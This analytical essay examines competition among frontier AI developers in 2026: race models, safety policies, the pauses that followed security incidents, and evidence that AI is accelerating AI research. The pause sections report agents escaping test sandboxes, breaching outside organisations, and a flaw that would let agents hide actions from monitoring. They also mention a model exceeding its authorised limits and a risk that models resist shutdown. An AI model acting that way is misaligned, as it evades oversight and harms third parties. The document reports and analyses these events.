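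Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A danger of 0.9 used to allow either outcome, but now it rules out the race. This is more hopeful than Gan's result, in which companies use up part of any safety improvement by going faster. But pacing can come too late, because a leader already far ahead of safety may prefer to keep racing rather than wait for safety to catch up.

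### Capabilities that rivals can't see

Internal deployment can hide a developer's progress from its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. A company that secretly starts racing can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't go faster than full speed, so it never closes the gap.

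The temptation to cheat grows with the delay. If the danger is below the lower threshold, companies won't pace however short the delay is. Above the higher threshold, they can pace however long it is. In between, they can pace only if the delay is short enough, and the longest delay that still allows pacing shrinks quickly as the danger falls. With a discount rate of 3 and the other values above, it is about 0.61 units of time when the danger is 0.9, but only 0.09 when the danger is 0.6. These units don't correspond to months or years.

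Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from revealing their progress before deployment, perhaps through independent evaluators working inside them. Rivals could then respond to cheating sooner. But racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay in responding, so inspections would allow companies to pace themselves without ensuring that they do.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman seem to reach the opposite conclusion about information because they ask a different question. In their model, a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting safety, and can't offer to slow down if the rival does too. Information about capabilities may therefore be harmful in a race that nobody can leave, but information about what rivals are doing can help teams leave the race.

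### Where the models differ

| Model | What each developer chooses | What it gains by being ahead | Where the danger comes from | What rivals can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | A level of safety, once | Victory in a single race | The winner's lack of safety | Nothing or everyone's capability in the cases above |
| Gan | A fixed share of compute for research | Better odds of a commercial prize | Every company's research and models | They don't react during the takeoff |
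| Fudenberg and Koh, July | When to stop for good | Higher profits | Advances in the leading technology | When a rival stops, at once or after a delay |
| Fudenberg and Koh, September | Its speed at every moment | Higher profits | How far the leader is ahead of safety | All progress, or only deployed models |

If rivals can quickly catch up, arriving first should be worth less, giving developers less reason to race. In Gan's model, halving the value of a head start cuts the research share from 50% to 8% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Doubling the value raises the research share to 95%, the most the model allows.

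Developers' beliefs about the race may matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. The insurance researcher Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that industry leaders talk about AGI as if winning the race would decide humanity's future. A company that believes this will act as if the prize is enormous, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly.

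The models also assume that developers agree on how dangerous AI is. In all of them, a company that thinks the danger is negligible has no reason to slow down, even if it can see everything its rivals do. The models include only dangers to the companies themselves, so a developer that could get richer by causing harm that fell entirely on other people would have no reason to stop. A developer that cared about the public would be more willing to slow down than the models predict.

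### Whether customers and insurers reward caution

The usual reply is that safety also attracts customers, who don't want a coding assistant that deletes their files or a chatbot that invents company policies. Trout points out that a developer that stopped its models from hallucinating, or presenting false claims as fact, would have a large advantage over its competitors. Competition should encourage developers to spend more on preventing accidents that, like these, are frequent and affect customers.

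The models above are about a different danger, that of a rare catastrophe. Customers can't easily tell whether a developer has made one less likely, and most of the victims would be people who never bought the product. Trout expects competition to give developers much less reason to prevent such accidents, especially when they need to increase revenue quickly.

Liability is supposed to fill this gap by making companies pay for the harm they do to others. But a company can't pay more than it has. In 2025, Trout thought a sudden bill for $20 billion might bankrupt several AI start-ups, possibly including Anthropic. Anthropic has since raised about $81 billion in its IPO, so it could probably pay that bill, but neither it nor anyone else could pay for the kind of catastrophe that Gan models.

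Insurance can make a company pay for risk before anything goes wrong. If a developer had a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, a fair premium would be $200 million a year, and halving the risk would save it $100 million a year. This incentive is real but small, because $200 million is little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Trout accepts that fair premiums alone wouldn't remove a developer's incentive to race, because the developer would still be comparing the same costs and benefits.

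Besides charging premiums, insurers can inspect companies, refuse to cover careless ones and pay for safety research. In the United States, car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. An insurer that covers several competing developers doesn't care which of them wins, only how much damage they do. If it covered the whole industry, it would have a reason to consider the risk that each developer imposes on the others.

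Trout doesn't expect this to happen without government intervention. Ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophic risks, and a developer that expects to go bankrupt after a disaster has little reason to insure against it. Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Trout therefore recommends a law requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they own together. Trout works for an AI insurance company that could benefit from such a law, although the company didn't fund the research.

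Even this arrangement would work only for disasters that leave the insurer able to pay. If a catastrophe destroyed the whole industry, as it does in Gan's model and both of Fudenberg and Koh's, a jointly owned insurer would fail along with its owners. It might still improve safety through inspections and research, but the threat of paying claims wouldn't give it a reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

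## The view that a careful developer should stay in front

Some people who think the race is dangerous have joined it anyway, because they expect someone to build powerful AI regardless and would rather it were someone careful. Two of the three leading developers exist partly because of this argument. In a 2015 email, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the email in its case against OpenAI's later restructuring. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose.

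### The argument

The fullest statement of this view is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic said it might prefer slower progress but didn't expect it. It thought the most serious dangers might appear only in AI near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers far behind the frontier would therefore be studying the wrong systems. OpenAI had similarly said in its 2018 charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough.

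Proponents also argue that a lead gives a careful developer time to work on safety. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case for the United States and its allies rather than for one company. He feared that China might otherwise be the first to build AI far beyond human ability. He thought democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead for safety work, but that a lead of a month or two would leave little time for it. By the same reasoning, a company that is three months ahead can spend two months on safety and still arrive first, while one that is two weeks ahead can't.

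The argument for a careful developer staying in front holds only if others are about to build the same AI anyway. The developer must also be able to do something at the frontier that it couldn't do from further back, and it must stay careful once it is there. Its arrival must not speed up rivals so much that the extra danger outweighs the good it does.

### Would someone else build it anyway?

As of December 2026, any one leading company is probably replaceable. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would still sell models of about the same ability. The short catch-up lags also suggest that one company's absence wouldn't delay a capability for long. But followers catch up quickly partly because they learn from the leaders. If Chinese developers rely on distilling Claude and GPT models, they would be slower without those models, so today's lags make each leader look more replaceable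 than it is.

The claim was much less certain in 2015, and people who believed it helped make it true. In 2019, several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Their team then led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. This work gave other companies a reason to spend more.

The claim that AI will be developed "anyway" also describes only what one company can expect when it acts alone. Governments could stop all the developers at once, and Anthropic wanted to keep that option open. It wrote in 2023 that if safety turned out to be practically impossible, its role would be to sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

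Aschenbrenner's version is stronger on this point, since China wouldn't stop because an American company did. But according to Epoch AI, Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average, less than the year or two he hoped for. An American company also can't use that lead to pause alone. If Anthropic stopped for three months, the United States would probably still be ahead of China, but OpenAI and Google would be ahead of Anthropic.

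### What a place at the frontier is good for

Anthropic argued in 2023 that paying for access to someone else's model isn't enough for serious safety research, and that it had to develop large models itself. That argument is less convincing now that researchers can inspect and retrain open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed ones. Researchers who rely on those models would still miss any danger that appears first in the newest ones.

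Outsiders can study those too, if the developer lets them in. METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety group, found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. AI agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified this.

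A leading developer might also set an example. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. In a post explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have done so, and note that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Some of these companies might have written a framework anyway, but the spread of these frameworks is probably the best evidence that a careful developer can change what others do.

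Anthropic had less success in persuading governments. It had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a dangerous threshold would convince them to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in. Being first gave Anthropic early access to the evidence, but the evidence wasn't clear enough to persuade anyone.

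### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its charter, OpenAI accepted that another developer might be the careful leader. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI was then a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, because it needed far more money than donors would give. It later planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after public opposition and talks with two state attorneys general. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) said the nonprofit would control a new public benefit corporation and own a large share of it. A public benefit corporation is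 a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. OpenAI completed the change that October.

The nonprofit therefore kept formal control, but it is no longer a disinterested overseer. OpenAI had said in advance that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion and that the new structure would help the company raise capital. If the nonprofit ordered a long pause, it would reduce the value of its own endowment. It might do so anyway, since it could do little good with the money after a catastrophe.

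OpenAI kept its whole charter after the restructuring, including the promise to assist a rival, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*. Six months later, Altman (2026) left the promise out of *Our principles*. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI could do that and remain a competitor. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman was more concerned with giving people access to AI than with having many companies provide it.

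The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company hadn't openly withdrawn the promise. But OpenAI could easily avoid keeping it, because it decides which rivals count as safety-conscious and how likely they are to succeed. As long as three developers keep taking the lead from one another, it can also reasonably say that no rival has come close to building AGI "before we do".

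### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. If the company couldn't keep up, the policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest security standards alone, citing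 RAND's finding that protection against the most capable state hackers isn't currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund found that it had always included an exception, at first only for extreme emergencies. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic also had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger an expensive pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They eventually decided that it was better for Anthropic to be honest than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep, but they worry that other companies will use the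 change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Anthropic still makes some promises to delay. They cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The table summarises these promises from the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
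|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety measures, delaying if necessary |
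| A close race in which some competitor hasn't contained the risk | No promise to delay |

The last row isn't in the policy, but it follows from the other two. It describes the situation in which developers have the most reason to cut corners. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, so it might still pause in this one. But it has promised to use a lead for safety only if the lead is clear, and in November three developers released flagship models within nine days.

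This fits the careful-leader argument, because a developer that is level with its rivals can't slow down without falling behind. But it means outsiders can't rely on the developer's caution in a close race, and they also have to rely on a policy that Anthropic can rewrite. The company published five versions of it between February and July, mostly with modest changes. Its board has to approve each version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

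### What investors can change

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November can't use their votes to end its safety policies, because the founders' special share outvotes them on most matters and the trust elects most of the board. Strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the founders' control can end. If the group that holds their special share has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, the share becomes worthless 450 days later. Under the same arrangements, public investors can't stop the founders and the board from weakening a policy.

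Anthropic's need for money gives investors more influence. A single equipment lease will cost it about $125.2 billion over five years, or about $25 billion a year, according to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. At that rate, this one lease would take more than a third of its revenue.

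Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that Anthropic warned that some large customers could cut their spending or leave. They would have a reason to leave if a rival sold a clearly better model while Anthropic was withholding one. Pausing training is easier to afford than withholding a finished model, because the company can keep selling its existing models and use the idle chips to serve customers, at least until those models fall behind.

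Share sales can also help a developer pay for caution. Anthropic (2026) first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) raised this to 980 million shares at $83. The company's own part of the sale came to about $79 billion, enough to pay the rent on that lease for three years. Investors bought after reading a prospectus with about 94 pages of risks, including a catastrophe too large to insure and models that might resist being shut down. They evidently accepted those risks and the founders' control. But they were paying for growth, and Anthropic will find it harder to raise money again if it disappoints them.

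OpenAI may soon face the same pressure. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that it filed confidentially for an IPO in June and may list by early 2027. In September, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't list in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, and that even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade was unacceptable. Safety may not have been the only reason, since other companies were postponing share sales that autumn because markets were falling.

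### The pauses of 2026

Besides making promises, both companies stopped some of their work in 2026, although neither had a binding agreement with its rivals.

OpenAI's first pause came after its AI agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face. It also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. In August, it stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system added 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026)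 reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

Anthropic also stopped some work that summer. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The commercial cost was probably small, since the company kept releasing new models.

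OpenAI's second training pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences, and the agents found ways to escape their isolated environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut its training environments off from the internet and resumed training on 1 October.

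Rivals didn't pause when OpenAI did. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace across the industry. Anthropic may not have been trying to exploit the pause, since OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced it until a few days later. OpenAI also didn't disclose until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies can restrain themselves together only if they notice quickly when a rival stops or starts, and disclosures made days or weeks late don't help much with that.

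OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI made this decision because the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, about a week after new models from Anthropic and Google. The decision therefore cost OpenAI several weeks of sales and let both rivals release first.

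These episodes show that a leading developer can pause briefly and remain at the frontier. Each of OpenAI's two training pauses was much shorter than the roughly seven weeks that the median leading model has stayed in first place. The episodes are weaker evidence that a developer would accept a long pause. Both companies were responding to failures that had already happened, and each had a commercial reason to prevent more, since customers and regulators don't want AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers. A careful developer would find it harder to pause for a danger that hadn't yet harmed anyone and would take a year to fix.

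### Does another careful company make the race worse?

Critics reply that each careful entrant gives the other developers one more rival to beat. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, and Musk, who had also left, founded xAI. Each new company hired researchers and bought chips.

Gan's model supports the critics. In it, adding a third racing company to the first two raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. Even a very careful third company that does almost no capability research raises it to 57%, because the other two go faster than they would with only each other to beat. The comparison doesn't include any laws the careful company might help to pass or any rivals it might persuade, which are much of the reason for having such a company.

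The usual reply is that staying out leaves the field to less careful people, and Anthropic's own history supports this. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and the rush to build chatbots began. By March 2023, Anthropic was deploying Claude, on the grounds that public models had nearly caught up. Holding Claude back may have delayed the race by a few months, but it couldn't prevent it.

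Critics can use the same story. In 2023, Anthropic said that it generally didn't publish research on capabilities because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new ones. In November 2026, it advertised a model that, it claimed, led on most benchmarks. Each step was a reasonable response to what rivals were doing, but a company that always responds this way will move about as fast as its rivals.

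Nobody can check what would have happened if these companies had stayed out. Google invented the Transformer and had plenty of computing power, so it might have built similar products a few years later, with less pressure to release them quickly. Another start-up might have taken OpenAI's place without writing a charter. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful or faster. Other companies copied Anthropic's frameworks, which counts in its favour, but nobody has a good estimate of how much Anthropic sped up OpenAI and Google.

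## Whether AI research is speeding up enough to widen a lead

A lead of a few weeks would matter much more if the leader's models helped it develop new models faster than its rivals could. People who expect a permanent lead think automating AI research will have this effect, while those who expect rivals to catch up think followers will automate soon enough to stay close.

Both groups have in mind the same loop, in which a developer uses its best model to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. This work produces a better model, which does more of the work next time. Many technologies help improve themselves a little, so the loop alone doesn't mean that progress will accelerate. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

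Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether software progress would speed up or slow down if AI did all the research and the developer got no more chips. Doubling software efficiency would let the same chips run about twice as many AI researchers. Progress then speeds up if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work, and slows down if it takes more. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each takes three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27.

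Eth and Davidson looked at how quickly past research had improved AI algorithms and concluded that progress could outpace the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), adds that the outcome also depends on how much automation speeds up research at the start and how close software already is to its limits. Both papers are about full automation of AI research, which no developer claims to have reached.

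### How a gap can triple while the lag stays the same

Suppose the leader is four months ahead and both developers are improving at the same pace. The leader then reaches a milestone, perhaps a model that can do much of the leader's research, and triples its pace. The follower reaches the same milestone four months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken twelve months at the old pace, so the capability gap has tripled, but the follower is still only four months behind in time.

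What happens over the following year depends on how much the milestone helps the follower.

| Follower's pace after the milestone | Capability gap a year later, in months of progress at the old pace | Lag a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 36 | 12 months |
| Doubled | 24 | 8 months |
| Tripled | 12 | 4 months |

If the follower speeds up as much as the leader did, the gap stops growing. It grows without limit only if the leader stays faster. Even the first row is milder than RAND's self-reinforcing term, which makes a gap grow faster as it widens.

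The leader's advantage can therefore grow a lot even if the lag stays at a few months, like the lags between open and closed models. The example also shows why evidence about one developer isn't enough to show that a lead is widening. If Anthropic has doubled its pace, OpenAI and Google may have too.

### What could hold the loop back

Eth and Davidson considered two practical obstacles: training a model from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often takes a lot of compute. They thought developers could get around both, partly because better algorithms also mean that training runs and experiments need less compute.

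Other researchers think experiments are a more serious limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, making all the other work instantaneous would only double its pace. A company with more chips could run more experiments at once, so this limit would favor the developers that already have the most compute.

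AI may also speed up only some parts of the research. If two processes each account for half the compute needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient, training needs about 55% of the original compute. Making that process a thousand times more efficient would still leave the total just over half, because the other process hasn't changed. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts, accelerating for a while and then slowing until AI can help with whatever is holding it back.

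They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI might become much better at optimising code and solving mathematical problems, where a computer can check the answer, without becoming much better at messier work. A developer could then gain a large lead in AI research but only a small one in the products that most customers use.

### What the companies report

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without any human. "Leads" is AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any of the work Anthropic measured, but in more than 90% of it Claude at least collaborated, doing large parts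 of the task under close direction.

To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic was therefore using its own product to rate that product's importance. The method is still better than the earlier one. In February, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers, according to a review by METR.

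The index measures who does the work, which is different from how fast the work goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The remaining human work can also become a bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for someone to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

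On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully had needed human intervention.

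OpenAI's researchers use AI much more than they used to. A chart in the company's report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. But the chart doesn't show how much faster the research went. OpenAI has also advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, though this claim doesn't appear in the 81-page system card, the technical document published with the model.

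Both companies have reasons to present the speed-up as large. They sell the tools in question and need investors. Both have also called for a slower pace, and evidence of rapid acceleration supports that case.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from METR, an outside organisation that worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held around 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

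METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

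METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. On that guess, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic had not claimed a doubling in its own published estimates of the overall acceleration, which were 1.5 times or more in the Opus 5.5 system card and 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 system card.

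METR's estimate is higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The estimate surprised many people, including METR's team. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

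The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence. The estimates came from informal Slack polls, and a person who finishes their own tasks faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

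Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this.

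Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If he is right, Anthropic has useful methods that at least some of its rivals lack, which would help it widen a lead. But a company would probably want to keep such details private even if its closest rivals already knew most of them.

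If Anthropic had doubled its pace for a year while its rivals kept to theirs, it would have gained a year of progress on them. Public comparisons show no such gain. In early November, models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were within two points of one another on a composite index. Google and OpenAI may have sped up too, Anthropic's unreleased models may have been further ahead than its public ones, or the true acceleration may be near the bottom of METR's range.

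METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for the difference besides Anthropic accelerating more than everyone else. Anthropic's earlier scores might understate how good its models were, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. So the investigation is fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling ahead of other developers.

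### Faster, but not yet self-sustaining

Cunningham and colleagues' paper was out by July, more than three months before METR's report. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Several of them, including Cunningham, work at METR or have other ties to the field, so the two aren't entirely independent.

Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three numbers:

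return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

They set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 when they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points have to make AI useful enough to triple research effort again, which means raising it by about 15% per point.

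The paper roughly estimates the actual productivity gain at 9% per point. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. The paper argues that even the fourfold figure is too high, because employees reported it themselves.

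The answer changes if algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold, as a newer estimate cited in the paper suggests. With everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the estimated 9% is enough. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that internal coding took up 100 times as large a share of its research compute in July as it had six months earlier. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough but is getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of them add that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

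This conclusion is consistent with METR's finding that the pace has doubled. Suppose each 1% improvement from people and new chips enables another 0.5% through the loop, which enables another 0.25%, and so on. The total is 2%, so a loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself can still double the pace. The acceleration would fade if people and chips stopped adding the first 1%. A developer in this position still depends on its compute and its investors, and a follower that has both can run the same kind of loop.

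### Research that AI still does badly

AI agents do best when they have a numerical score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested them on questions without one. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and internet access. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

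The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions similar to those the human authors had taken. But both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. In both cases they abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

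Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Still, the test covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, had argued before the test that AI will spread slowly, although they published the reviews and one of the agents' papers so that others can judge. Newer models might do better.

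METR found similar limits on a different kind of task. It gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised many times. Each further 1% gain in speed had taken people roughly 16 hours of work. The Decoder reports that the agents made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that can pick apples only from the low branches. The robot saves a lot of work at first, but people still have to pick the rest.

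The technology writer Ramez Naam is sceptical for a related reason. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading is a reason for caution about the rising figures for spending and code, but he wrote before METR published its findings on Anthropic's unreleased models.

These results are compatible with a doubling of pace, because staff at Anthropic told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant. An agent that can't choose the question or recognise a dead end can still be very useful to a researcher who can. This also makes good researchers more valuable, at least for now, and those researchers can move to a rival.

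### What would settle the question

If a lead is widening, the capability gap between first and third place should grow. Third place is a better comparison than second because two developers might pull away from the others together. According to Stanford HAI (2026), Anthropic led the Arena ranking, which is based on users' votes between pairs of answers, with 1,503 points in March. xAI had 1,495 and Google 1,494. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a nine-point gap means users would prefer Anthropic's answer to Google's only about 51% of the time. If the gap grew over several rounds of releases, on tests the best models can't yet max out, that would support the prediction of a permanent lead.

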